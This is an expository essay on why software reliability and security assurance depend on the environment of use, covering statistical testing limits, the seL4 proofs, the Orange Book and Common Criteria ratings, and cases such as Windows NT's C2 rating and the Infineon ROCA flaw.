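The formula is valid only if the tester draws the inputs from the profile of use, notices every failure and tests the same program that buyers will run. The two-site example shows why the profile matters. At the first site, the program's failure probability is 0.00002, so it has about a 91% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. If it passes, the tester would correctly conclude that its failure probability at that site is below 0.001. At the second site, its failure probability is 0.005, five times that limit.

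Only about five of the 4,603 tests would have used unusual inputs. If the program passed all five, the tester could say with 99% confidence only that it fails on no more than 60% of unusual inputs. Half of the inputs at the second site are unusual, so the strongest claim the tester could make for that site is that the failure probability is below about 30%. In 2017, Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo worked out general formulas for calculating such limits when the test profile differs from the profile of use.

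A tester who knew that the mix might change could run 4,603 tests on each class instead. If the program passed all 9,206, the limit of 0.001 would hold for every possible mix of the two classes. This program would almost certainly fail, since it would get about 46 of the tests on unusual inputs wrong. General claims can therefore be practical to test if there are only a few classes and the tester knows what they are. With a thousand classes, the same approach would take 4.6 million tests.

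### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers aim to keep the most dangerous failures of aircraft systems below one per billion hours. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion hours of failure-free testing, or some 525,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than 500 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem, including methods that extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers find and fix bugs.

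A common suggestion is to have two teams write the same program separately, so that one version can take over if the other fails. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because different programmers may make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. To check, engineers would have to measure how often the two versions fail together, which takes about as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

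Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if an assessor starts with no useful knowledge about a program and it then runs for t hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends this kind of testing for its most demanding level, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is very difficult.

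This limit supports neither side in the dispute about ratings, because even a buyer who states the intended use in full detail can't run half a million years of tests. A claim that strong needs other grounds, such as a proof.

### Claims about many environments

A proof about one environment, W, has the form W, S ⊢ R. A general claim is that the same deduction works for every W in a named class, such as "dry runways", "all runways" or "all computers with this processor". In these terms, people who want systems judged for a stated use and people who want a general rating disagree about how large the class should be and whether the certificate has to name it.

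A proof that a system meets a requirement in one class of environments also holds for any narrower class, because extra assumptions can't make a valid deduction invalid. A proof that covers all runways, for example, also covers dry ones. Widening the class means removing assumptions, so somebody has to check whether the proof still works. A claim that a system is trustworthy in every environment is false for almost every requirement that matters. Buyers want lifts to arrive and aircraft to stop, and there is always some environment, such as one where a cable has come loose, in which the right signal from the computer has no effect. This doesn't rule out rating schemes, which only need a class wide enough for their buyers.

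Designers can often improve a product so that it works in a wider class of conditions. Jackson says that early pendulum clocks ran faster in winter and slower in summer. Nobody could sensibly sell a clock for one season only, so clockmakers invented a pendulum that compensated for changes in temperature. Pendulum clocks still don't work on ships at sea, which Jackson accepts as one of the restrictions engineers design within.

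Sometimes no program can cover a wider class of conditions. If an aircraft has only a wheel sensor, the computer detects no pulses in flight and may detect none during aquaplaning. Reverse thrust should be off in flight and on during aquaplaning, but a program that receives the same signals in both cases can't treat them differently, so the aircraft needs another sensor. In other cases, the class is hard to define. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) notes that most automated driving systems depend on a careful description of the conditions in which they may operate. Under the British Highway Code, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. To turn that rule into a specification, engineers have to assume how other drivers will behave, and the safety claim is in doubt whenever somebody behaves differently.

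### Contracts between components

Engineers can write a claim about a class of environments as an *assume-guarantee contract*, a statement that a component will deliver a guarantee wherever an assumption is true. For example, a payroll program might guarantee correct payslips if the operating system returns files exactly as the program saved them. The operating system might guarantee to return files that way if the disk works. Together, they guarantee correct payslips if the disk works, and the buyer no longer has to assume anything about files.

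Contracts also define precisely when one component is at least as good as another. A new component can safely replace an old one if it assumes no more than the old one and guarantees at least as much. An evaluator can establish this without knowing everywhere the old component is used, as long as every use relies only on its contract.

Contracts between two programs are circular when each program's guarantee depends on what the other does. Reasoning from such contracts can show that something bad never happens, but not that something good eventually does. For example, if each program guarantees never to send a malformed message unless it has already received one, then neither will ever send one, because neither can be the first. But if each guarantees to answer if the other answers first, it doesn't follow that either will answer, because both guarantees hold even if neither ever does.

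The best-known proof about an operating system concerns a small kernel called seL4. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code in seL4 always behave as the kernel's specification allows. It follows, for instance, that the kernel never crashes. The proof holds whichever programs run on the kernel, including hostile ones and ones nobody has written yet, so it comes closer than any amount of testing to the general assurance that buyers want from a rating.

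The proof also has a list of assumptions. In 2009, these included:

- the hardware works as its manufacturer describes
- the compiler translates the C code correctly
- the parts written in assembly language, which the proof didn't cover, are correct
- the code that starts the kernel is correct

In 2013, Thomas Sewell and colleagues showed that seL4's machine code matches its C code on one type of processor, so users of that version no longer had to trust the compiler. In the same year, Toby Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 can stop information from passing between programs that are supposed to be separate. That proof requires particular settings and doesn't cover secrets that leak through small differences in timing. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, used such differences to read secrets on many common processors.

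Installing seL4 on a different processor would widen the class of systems the proof has to cover. Although the source code might be identical, the old proof wouldn't apply until somebody had checked its assumptions about the hardware and redone the parts that depended on them. The same is true if a buyer adds a device that can write directly to memory, since it could change the kernel's data without going through the kernel. And because seL4 leaves files and networking to other programs, an accountant who used it for payroll would still need evidence that those programs and the payroll program worked correctly.

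### Moving evidence to a new environment

Assessors usually know something about a program before they test it, perhaps from code reviews or an earlier version. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify those probabilities. Bishop, Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed an alternative called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

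For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that a program has no faults but have no idea how often it would fail if it does have some. The program then runs 1,000 times without failing. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of probability belongs to a program that fails about once in 1,000 runs. A much worse program would probably have failed already, and a much better one would rarely fail. The probability that the program will fail on its next run is therefore at most about 0.00004.

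The belief that the program has no faults can still apply in a new environment, provided the requirement and the assumptions behind that belief still hold, because a program that never fails on any class of input is reliable whatever the mix. The evidence from the 1,000 successful runs may not carry over. If the program does have a fault, it might fail every time in the new environment, so in the worst case the probability of failure rises from 0.00004 to 0.1. If the assessor can show that no kind of input becomes more than twice as common, it rises only to 0.00008.

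People often argue that a system's record should carry over to a new version or environment that is at least as good as the old one. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao found in 2020 that this argument can make an assessor overconfident even when its premise is certain. Suppose that an old program has a 90% chance of being faultless and a 10% chance of having a fault that makes it fail, on average, once in ten runs. A new version has the same 90% chance of being faultless, but if it is faulty it fails only once in 1,000 runs, so it is no worse. If an assessor uses the old program's probabilities for the new version, 1,000 successful runs will seem to show that it has practically no risk of failure, since a program that failed once in ten runs would almost certainly have failed by then. But the new version's fault is easier to miss because it causes failures less often. A faulty new version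 has about a 37% chance of completing all 1,000 runs without failing, so the correct probability of failure on the next run is about 0.00004.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao extended this work in 2021 to evidence from different but related environments, with examples from vehicles and nuclear plants. They found that such evidence can raise confidence substantially in some cases but not others. Beliefs that sound alike in ordinary language, such as versions of the claim that a new environment is "no worse", can support quite different conclusions when stated precisely.

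Also in 2021, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini analysed what happens when a company puts a few driverless cars on the road and adds more as they avoid accidents. They found that this approach can be sound in some circumstances, because each step requires confidence only about a limited amount of further driving. In Littlewood and Strigini's simpler calculation from 1993, a system that has run for 100,000 hours without a failure has a 99% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only an even chance of running another 100,000. These figures assume that conditions stay the same. A company that moved its cars from a dry city to a snowy one would have to start again with a few cars, unless its engineers could say which conditions had become more common and by how much.

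## Official security ratings, from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In the late 1960s, the US armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how this need arose at the Air Force's Military Airlift Command. The command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service, but it sometimes had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to handle both kinds on one mainframe, whose users would include people with no clearance.

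In 1970, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the technology of the day could not adequately protect classified information from uncleared users of the same machine. The task force, chaired by Willis Ware, also expected each system to need official approval before it began operating, so at this stage the experts were thinking about whole installations.

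For most of the 1970s, the Pentagon paid contractors to build secure operating systems. Late in the decade, an official named Steve Walker led a change of strategy. The government would publish criteria, manufacturers would build products to meet them, and experts would grade the results. Since many kinds of buyers would use the same products, the grade couldn't depend on any one use.

### What the grades meant

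The criteria appeared in August 1983 under the title *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, and people called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. The US Department of Defense (1985) later reissued them as a standard that its own agencies had to use. A Computer Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) assigned each product to one of seven classes, in four divisions from D to A:

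| Class | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| D | Nothing: the product failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users can control who has access to their files |
| C2 | The system also identifies each user and logs what they do |
| B1 | The system labels data and enforces rules that users can't change |
| B2 | The design has a clear structure and a formal model of its security rules |
| B3 | A simple, tamperproof core checks every access |
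| A1 | The functions are those of B3, but formal methods support the design |

In division C, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. From B1 upwards, the system also gives each file a label, such as "Secret", and compares it with the user's clearance. The owner can't waive this check. A related rule prevents programs run by someone with a Secret clearance from writing to a file with a lower label. Without this rule, a program with a hidden purpose could copy secrets into a file that uncleared people can read.

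The idea behind the higher classes came from a study that James Anderson's firm produced for the Air Force in 1972. It proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt to use data against rules about who may do what. Any mechanism that does this job has to meet three conditions:

- nobody can tamper with it
- no program can bypass it
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely

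The Orange Book's broader term is the *trusted computing base*, meaning all the hardware and software responsible for enforcing the rules. It may be a small kernel or, in a less carefully designed product, the whole operating system. Only a flaw in the trusted computing base should make it possible to break the rules.

This design helps explain why anyone hoped to judge a product without knowing its use. If the trusted computing base checks every access, evaluators don't need to read the payroll program or anything else a buyer might install. Even a malicious program couldn't open a file that the rules deny it. The claim later proved about seL4 is of the same kind.

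The Orange Book required weaker evidence than that proof provides. For the lower classes, evaluators relied mostly on tests. For A1, the manufacturer had to apply formal methods to the design, but could use an informal argument to show that the finished code matched it. A team of at least three people had to test an A1 product for at least three months and devise at least 25 of its own attempts to get past the product's security.

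### What a rating left undecided

In the preface to the Orange Book, the Department of Defense describes the criteria as "intended to be application-independent". Appendix A calls product evaluation "completely divorced" from potential applications and "particular processing environments". Yet the introduction warns that a rating is neither certification nor accreditation for any specific use. "Certification" here means an assessment of whether a particular system's security suits its mission, which an official would use in deciding whether to accredit that system.

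Appendix A also lists what that further assessment must consider, including the users, the applications, the sensitivity of the data, the locks on the doors, the vetting of staff and the security of communications. The department was dividing the work so that evaluators at the Computer Security Center would find out what a product could enforce, and local officials would decide whether this was enough for their site. These claims are consistent as long as nobody treats a grade as permission to use the product.

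Even so, the criteria assume a good deal about how a system will be used. Class C1 presupposes cooperating users who work with data of the same sensitivity. The required features resemble those of general-purpose operating systems, and the department accepted that people might need to interpret them differently for a factory controller or a communications processor. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, adds that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers. He was one of the Orange Book's original architects, so this is good evidence of what the architects intended.

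The Orange Book also states that a system can be secure only with respect to its enforcement of a specific policy. The policies behind its classes mainly aim to keep information from people who shouldn't see it. In Zave and Jackson's notation, the department had largely fixed R, the requirement, before it evaluated any product, which made a general rating much easier to design. The accountant in the earlier example could learn from a C2 rating that the system identifies each person who opens the payroll file, but not whether it will print the right salaries.

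The department made a stronger claim about assurance, holding that the requirements for testing, analysis and careful design applied to every kind of system "without special interpretation". This is plausible for working methods, since clear design helps people find mistakes in both payroll software and missile software. But evaluators still need to know which behaviour would be a mistake, and that depends on what the system is required to do.

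### Choosing a class for a site

Officials still had to work out which class their own installation needed. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) gave them a formula:

risk index = Rmax − Rmin

Rmax is the rating of the most sensitive data on the system, and Rmin is the rating of its least-cleared user. A user with no clearance is rated 0, one with a Confidential clearance 2, and one with a Secret clearance 3. Confidential and Secret data are also rated 2 and 3, but Top Secret data is rated 5. The Center made the step from Secret to Top Secret data larger because losing Top Secret data causes "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, whereas losing Secret data causes only "serious damage". Ratings of 6 and 7 are for information that also belongs to specially restricted categories.

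If the least-cleared user's rating is at least as high as the data's, the index is normally 0. The index then determines the minimum class:

| Risk index | Open environment | Closed environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | usually C2 | usually C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |

In this table, an environment is closed if the people who write the applications have sufficient clearances and the site controls changes to its software well enough to keep hostile code out. Otherwise, it is open.

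Suppose a system holds Top Secret data. If every user has at least a Secret clearance, the index is 5 − 3 = 2, and class B2 is enough. If some users have only a Confidential clearance, the index is 3, so the site needs B3 in an open environment but only B2 in a closed one. If some users have no clearance, the index is 5, which the Center considered beyond the technology of the day. The site would then also need other protection, such as guards or stricter vetting.

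The official documents differ on this last case. The guidance, as transcribed online, sets the same rule for both kinds of environment. But the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), issued the same day, allows an A1 system with uncleared users to hold Top Secret data if the environment is closed.

The rationale includes an example in which the required class changes while the computer stays the same. A system in an open environment holds Secret data, and its least-cleared users have Confidential clearances. The index is 1, so B1 is enough. Then the site starts sending the system's supposedly unclassified reports to uncleared people without a responsible person checking them first. The recipients now count as users, although they never touch the machine, so the index rises to 3 and the site needs a B3 system.

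So the Center expected different sites to need different classes, but it reduced each site to very few facts. The rationale acknowledges that the severity of the threat, the importance of the mission and the need to keep the system running also affect risk. The formula leaves them out because the risk index "can be uniformly applied". Officials could require a higher class if they saw additional risks, but had no formula for doing so.

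### What a simple formula missed

In *Determining Security Requirements for Complex Systems with the Orange Book* (1985), Navy specialists Landwehr and Lubbes called a draft of this guidance "inadequate" for many complex systems. The draft treated someone who could only read a display the same as someone who could write and run programs, as long as both had the same clearance.

They added three risk factors, each with a score from 1 to 3:

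- the user's equipment, from a terminal that only receives messages to a programmable computer
- the connection, from a one-way message service to a direct or live network link
- what the system lets the user do, from reading its output to writing programs

The "system risk" is the sum of these scores, with one small exception. A table then combines it with the gap between user clearance and data sensitivity, which is calculated much as in the official guidance.

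Landwehr and Lubbes applied this to an imaginary system that tracks ships. It holds Top Secret data in several restricted categories, which has a rating of 7. Its analysts have every clearance they need. Some subscribers who receive its reports have only Secret clearances, with a rating of 3, so the gap is 4. The subscribers then ask for better equipment:

| Subscribers' access | Equipment | Connection | Functions | System risk | Class needed |
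| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receive-only terminals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | B2 |
| Personal computers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | B3 |
| Personal computers that send requests over a live network | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | A1 |

The official formula gives an index of 4 in all three cases and therefore requires A1 in an open environment from the start. It would make the Navy pay for protection that the first arrangement may not need, and it would not show that the later changes add risk. For a gap of 2, the official guidance always requires B2, while the class in Landwehr and Lubbes's table ranges from C2 to B2.

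Landwehr and Lubbes counted the subscribers' terminals in the computer's rating, even though the terminals are outside its security boundary. They argued that the computer also has to resist attacks from outside that boundary, and that users with personal computers had proved better at defeating password schemes. They were also pleased that a change in design could change the required class, because an official could then estimate how much extra security new terminals would require.

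They also found that the Orange Book implicitly assumes a particular environment. It does not define one, but its predecessors grew out of work on computers that many people used at once, through directly connected terminals and with full freedom to write programs. On their scale, this environment has a system risk of 8 out of a possible 9. A class designed for such demanding conditions may be stricter than a simpler installation needs.

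Landwehr and Lubbes derived their numbers from worked examples and existing policy, not from records of successful attacks, and they accepted that nobody can quantify risk precisely. They objected to the way officials matched a class to a site, but they kept the Orange Book's classes and were content for someone else to grade the product in advance. Denning and Harbison later objected to more basic ideas about trust.

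### The case for one scale

The Department of Defense wanted the classes to give users a yardstick, guide manufacturers and provide a basis for purchasing contracts. A purchasing officer could ask for "class B2 or higher" without writing a long technical specification. A manufacturer could consult the Computer Security Center about a new product while the design was still easy to change.

The classes also gave manufacturers some freedom in how to meet them. In *An Approach to Determining Computer Security Requirements for Navy Systems*, Landwehr and Lubbes (1985) compared existing military directives to a law that requires lap and shoulder belts in cars, and the Orange Book to a law that requires a system for restraining passengers, which a manufacturer could satisfy with air bags. Although they criticized the Orange Book, they considered it the most comprehensive technical basis for security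 requirements then available.

A common scale also helped the government put pressure on the industry. In 1987, a US government committee issued a policy, under the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluators completed four evaluations in 1990 and 17 in 1994, according to figures in Lipner. Most major manufacturers had their operating systems evaluated for C2, and features it required, such as individual logins and records of what users do, are now common. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

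### Why the Orange Book ended

The higher classes attracted few buyers. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. That year, Digital Equipment cancelled its project for a high-security system because the market was too small, and IBM stopped selling its B2 system and gave it to another company. The Center had expected manufacturers to start with C2 and move up as demand grew, but commercial customers didn't want the labels and fixed rules of division B.

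One reason was that those rules suited some work much better than others. They seem to have been useful at an Air Force data centre in the Pentagon, where programmers with Secret clearances built models that analysts applied to Top Secret data. But a system with similar rules was almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried it for military email. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting some programs from the rules, but this weakened the mathematical argument that the rules kept secrets safe. The Orange Book's designers had wrongly expected its requirement to suit many buyers.

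Applying the criteria also proved harder than manufacturers had expected. An early draft named real systems as examples of each class, but the published version left them out, so evaluators had to interpret the text without them. In an online discussion in 1988, one participant defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Lipner also describes a product with a separate computer used only for administrative work, which ordinary users could not reach or run programs on. The evaluators still insisted that it isolate its trusted computing base from other programs, because the criteria required this. Applying fixed criteria in this case made extra work for the manufacturer, with little obvious benefit to anyone.

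Finally, the Center evaluated only products from US companies. Other countries set up their own schemes, so a manufacturer selling on both sides of the Atlantic might have to pay for two evaluations of one product. Governments began discussing a joint replacement in the early 1990s. Weak demand and duplicate schemes would have been problems even for a rating that measured the right things. Lipner was a reviewer of the Orange Book and a developer at Digital Equipment, so his account is well informed but largely reflects manufacturers' experience.

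### Adding the context to the paperwork

In 1991, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK jointly published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). ITSEC distinguished a *system*, which is a particular installation with a known purpose and surroundings, from a *product*, which many buyers can install in different places. Evaluators could examine either. The threats to a system were those found at its actual site, whereas a product's manufacturer had to state the intended use, the assumed surroundings and the threats it expected.

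ITSEC also separated what a product does from how much confidence evaluators have in it. The Orange Book had combined the two, so a manufacturer that wanted a thorough examination also had to add the security features of a high class. Under ITSEC, a manufacturer could choose which features to claim and then seek one of six assurance levels, E1 to E6. Evaluators could therefore assess properties the Orange Book had mostly neglected, such as whether a system stays available.

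The Common Criteria replaced both schemes at the end of the 1990s and are also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. Their central document is the *Security Target*, which a manufacturer writes for its own product. It lists threats, the rules that users' organisations want to enforce, and assumptions about the product's operating environment. It then states what the product and its environment must each achieve, and sets out detailed requirements for the product's functions and for the evaluation.

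A Security Target for the operating system in the earlier example might include the assumption that the computer has no network connection. Evaluators wouldn't test this assumption, because the Common Criteria require them to treat assumptions about the product's surroundings as true. They would check whether, under that assumption, the product does what the manufacturer claims. The resulting certificate is an assume-guarantee contract. It could be correct and useful to the accountant but give the owner of the web server no reason to trust the networking code.

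The evaluation usually has one of seven *Evaluation Assurance Levels*, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators mainly test the product's functions and check its documents. At EAL7, they also require a formally verified design. The level describes how thoroughly they examined the claims in the Security Target, and a manufacturer can have modest claims examined very thoroughly. Two operating systems at EAL4 may therefore offer different protection against different threats, and a buyer who compares only their levels is wrongly treating the levels like Orange Book classes.

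### From levels to profiles

When each manufacturer writes its own Security Target, buyers have trouble comparing products, and a manufacturer can choose assumptions that make its product easier to certify. A *Protection Profile* partly solves these problems by stating the threats, assumptions and requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. A group of buyers or a government agency can write one before any particular product exists.

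A profile the NSA published in 1999 carried over many of the requirements of class C2. It assumed that users would cooperate, that administrators would be neither careless nor hostile, and that any connected systems would be under the same management. This list expanded C1's brief remark about cooperating users into conditions that a buyer could check. According to its own text, the profile was also unsuitable for protection against determined, well-funded attackers. Buyers had to read the profile to learn all this, because the name of the level on the certificate didn't convey it.

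From around 2010, the US scheme moved away from levels altogether. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which runs the scheme, now requires each product to meet a profile it has approved for that product type. The profile also specifies the tests, so different laboratories should reach the same result more often. According to Lipner, the countries using the Common Criteria had come to doubt the benefit of detailed product examinations. In 2014, they agreed to recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, unless a product met a profile that several countries had developed together.

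A profile restores some of the comparability that the old scale provided. Buyers can compare two firewalls that meet the same profile, because both were evaluated against the same requirements under the same assumptions. Manufacturers can build to one specification, and US policy generally requires commercial security products for national security systems to have passed such an evaluation. But the scheme gave up a single scale for all products to allow more precise claims about each type, so buyers can't use the results to compare a firewall with a smart card.

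The European Union has kept levels. Its Common Criteria-based scheme, EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025 and is replacing the separate schemes of member countries. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ mainly in the skill and resources of the attackers a product should resist. A buyer can therefore infer something about the assumed attackers from the level's name alone. Under EU law, the level should also match the risk associated with the product's intended use. Manufacturers still write Security Targets and can use Protection Profiles. The most demanding attack tests are normally for types of product with their own evaluation rules, such as smart cards.

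EUCC certificates normally last no more than five years. During that time, the manufacturer must monitor the product for new vulnerabilities, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### Permission to operate

US agencies now usually call accreditation *authorisation to operate*. Under NIST's guide to the process, last revised in 2018, agencies first prepare the organisation and decide how much harm a system failure could cause. They then choose protective measures, put them in place and assess whether they work. A senior official reviews the results, including known weaknesses and plans to fix them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The agency must then keep monitoring the system, because changes in the software, the threats or the use may make that decision unsound.

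A certificate for an operating system can save work during the assessment, but the official can't learn from it who the users are or whether somebody has changed the settings. Lipner finds that the 1970 task force's proposals for approving systems were not radically different from Defense Department practice in 2014. In September 2025, the department announced a replacement for its version of the approval process, with more automation and continuous monitoring, partly because periodic paperwork could not keep up with changes to its systems.

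This local process also uses general assessments. Many agencies use the same cloud services. A US law passed in 2022 requires agencies to presume that an assessment from FedRAMP, the government's programme for cloud services, is adequate for their own authorisation decisions. An agency can still ask for more if it can show a need, and its own official must decide whether to use the service for the agency's data.

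## What happened to certified products

A successful attack on a certified product doesn't necessarily mean the certificate was wrong. The product may do everything the assessors confirmed, but the buyer used it in conditions they never considered. Or the certificate may be incorrect, and the product fails in the conditions it covers. Misapplied certificates support the view that trust needs a stated context. Incorrect certificates are a different problem, because they mislead even a buyer who keeps to every stated assumption.

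### Windows NT

On 31 July 1995, the NSA's evaluators gave Microsoft's Windows NT a C2 rating. That spring, a consultant at a military computing conference had read, copied and deleted protected files on a Windows NT PC, according to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995). He had started the machine from a floppy disk, so Windows NT wasn't running and couldn't check anything.

The NSA said that no operating system could receive a C2 rating unless it and its hardware prevented unauthorised people from doing this. The head of Microsoft's certification team explained that Windows NT had met this requirement because the evaluators tested it on two Compaq computers with disabled floppy drives. The rating was therefore correct for those machines, but not for an ordinary PC with a working drive.

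The Defense Information Systems Agency was planning to install Windows NT on every system connected to a 6,500-node network. In June, a contractor had reported to the agency that the floppy problem kept Windows NT from providing the required C2 features. The agency's chief information officer, Sarah Jane League, hadn't heard of the finding and had approved the installations. "We look to NSA for authority on these matters," she said. The Orange Book had warned against treating a rating as approval for a particular site.

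Microsoft answered that administrators had to restrict access to the power switch, the floppy drive and the computer's case. Security experts told Route Fifty that people in guarded buildings often thought such precautions unnecessary. Add-on cards that could lock the floppy drive cost $100 to $300 each. The Defense Department had bought nearly 100,000 copies of Windows NT, so a card for every copy would have cost about $10 million to $30 million.

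The 1995 rating also left out networking. *C2 Security*, a chapter of a Microsoft manual, says the rating "covers the base operating system"; the networking component was still being evaluated. In *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, Microsoft said it had left some components out to save time, not because they would fail. Outsiders couldn't check this. In October 1995, ITPro Today's *C2 Certification* already described Windows NT networks as possible parts of a C2-certified system, although the evaluators hadn't finished with a networked version.

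Windows NT 4.0 received a C2 rating for networked machines in December 1999. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* lists what the evaluators examined: four models of Compaq computer, one service pack, one additional patch and six configurations. But Symantec reported that people still disagreed about whether the rating covered networked machines.

Windows NT 4.0 was four years old by 2000. In *If you need C2 security, you'll have to stick with NT 4.0*, Menke (2000) interviewed the laboratory's technical director, who said that agencies with a firm requirement for C2 would have to wait at least two more years before adopting Windows 2000. Agencies that took the rating literally therefore had to use old software.

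Microsoft encouraged a looser reading of the evaluation, telling customers that it was significant even if they didn't use the C2 configuration, because it confirmed that Windows NT had "a strong, flexible security architecture". This is partly fair, since the evaluators had the full source code, and the routine that checks who may open a file probably works the same way in most configurations. But the evaluation doesn't support conclusions about anything the evaluators had switched off.

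### Windows 2000

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, with an added requirement for how Microsoft handles reported flaws. It also met the NSA's profile based on class C2, the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which is meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". Hardly any office computer in 2002 met the profile's condition that connected systems be "under the same management control", since anyone who opened a web page connected to a machine that someone else managed.

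Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist who was developing his own secure operating system, made this point in a widely read essay, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. He explained that the evaluators had carefully checked Windows 2000 against undemanding requirements, so "EAL4" meant little unless you knew the profile. Some readers objected that the NSA also describes the profile's environment as having "a moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002) replied to one of them in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, calling the word "moderate" very unfortunate and blaming "grade inflation". He thought people in the Common Criteria community exaggerated what the levels achieved because they feared that assurance would otherwise seem impossibly difficult.

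Shapiro was right about how little the certificate covered, but he went too far in treating it as official confirmation that Windows was insecure, because the evaluators had made no finding about hostile networks. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), Jarvis complained that people often overstate what an assurance level shows about a product's security. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) suggested calling Windows 2000 "securable" instead of secure.

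In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread to large numbers of Windows computers through a flaw in their networking code. The certified version of Windows 2000 had this flaw. Whether this made the certificate wrong depends on which official document one reads. Under the profile's assumptions, everyone on the network cooperates, so nobody would send a message that exploits the flaw. But NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), published by the body that oversaw the evaluation, states that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and may try to bypass the security controls. A dishonest employee could have used the same flaw from inside the office.

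Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared. Strictly speaking, anyone who installed the fix no longer had the certified product, because the certificate covered only Service Pack 3 with one named patch.

NIAP reports that the laboratory evaluating Windows 2000 ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and added tests of its own. Some critics thought such evaluations were empty. The security trainer Alan Paller said of those up to EAL4, "You are testing the paperwork," in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). This is too harsh for Windows 2000, but the tests NIAP describes mostly check that the security functions work rather than look for mistakes that a stranger could exploit.

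### PIN entry devices

In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge published a study of two devices on which British shoppers typed their PINs, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both. APACS, the trade association for British payments, described such devices as "Common Criteria Evaluated". Visa's rules required that tampering cost an attacker about $25,000 per device. The researchers found that someone with basic technical skills and cheap equipment could record card details and PINs as they passed between the card and the device.

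These devices were used where their makers intended, on shop counters, where staff and strangers handle them all day. Britain had switched to chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s, and the researchers reported the problem in late 2007, so the flawed devices had probably been in shops for a couple of years.

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson concluded that most of the individual protective measures worked as intended but that the designers had combined them badly. British banks had also issued cheaper cards that received the PIN unencrypted. Cards that could decrypt an encrypted PIN would have made PINs harder to steal. An evaluator who looked only at the device could easily miss this weakness because it depended partly on the cards people put into the device.

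The researchers asked for the evaluation reports but didn't get them, so outsiders couldn't see how thoroughly the laboratories had examined the devices. Ingenico replied that the attack required specialist knowledge and that criminals couldn't repeat it on a large scale. GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the British Common Criteria scheme, answered that it had never certified the devices. They had only been "evaluated", a distinction that few shopkeepers or cardholders could have known about.

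### Two flaws in Infineon's chips

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports and laptops. In October 2017, Matus Nemec and colleagues announced a flaw called ROCA in the software library that many of these chips used to create encryption keys. The keys had a hidden regularity, so someone who knew only the public half of a key could sometimes calculate the secret half. The library had been in chips certified at EAL5 or above since at least 2012, so the flaw went unnoticed for at least five years. The flaw did not depend on a change of context, because anyone may see a public key.

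Infineon answered that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified the function without anyone finding a mathematical weakness. This answer explains why Infineon trusted the function, but not why the evaluators missed the flaw.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs how the warning reached the government of Estonia, where about 750,000 identity cards were affected. In June 2017, an Austrian organisation sent a notice to all EU members. It named two affected products and a company that built products on Infineon's chips, but not Infineon itself. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library, so a search for products related to those in the notice wouldn't have found them. The government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

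Evaluating a component once can save work for every manufacturer that uses it, but a mistake then affects all their products. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) mapped the dependencies among 5,394 certified products. The most relied-on product was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw. Seventy-seven other certified products depended on it, directly or through another product.

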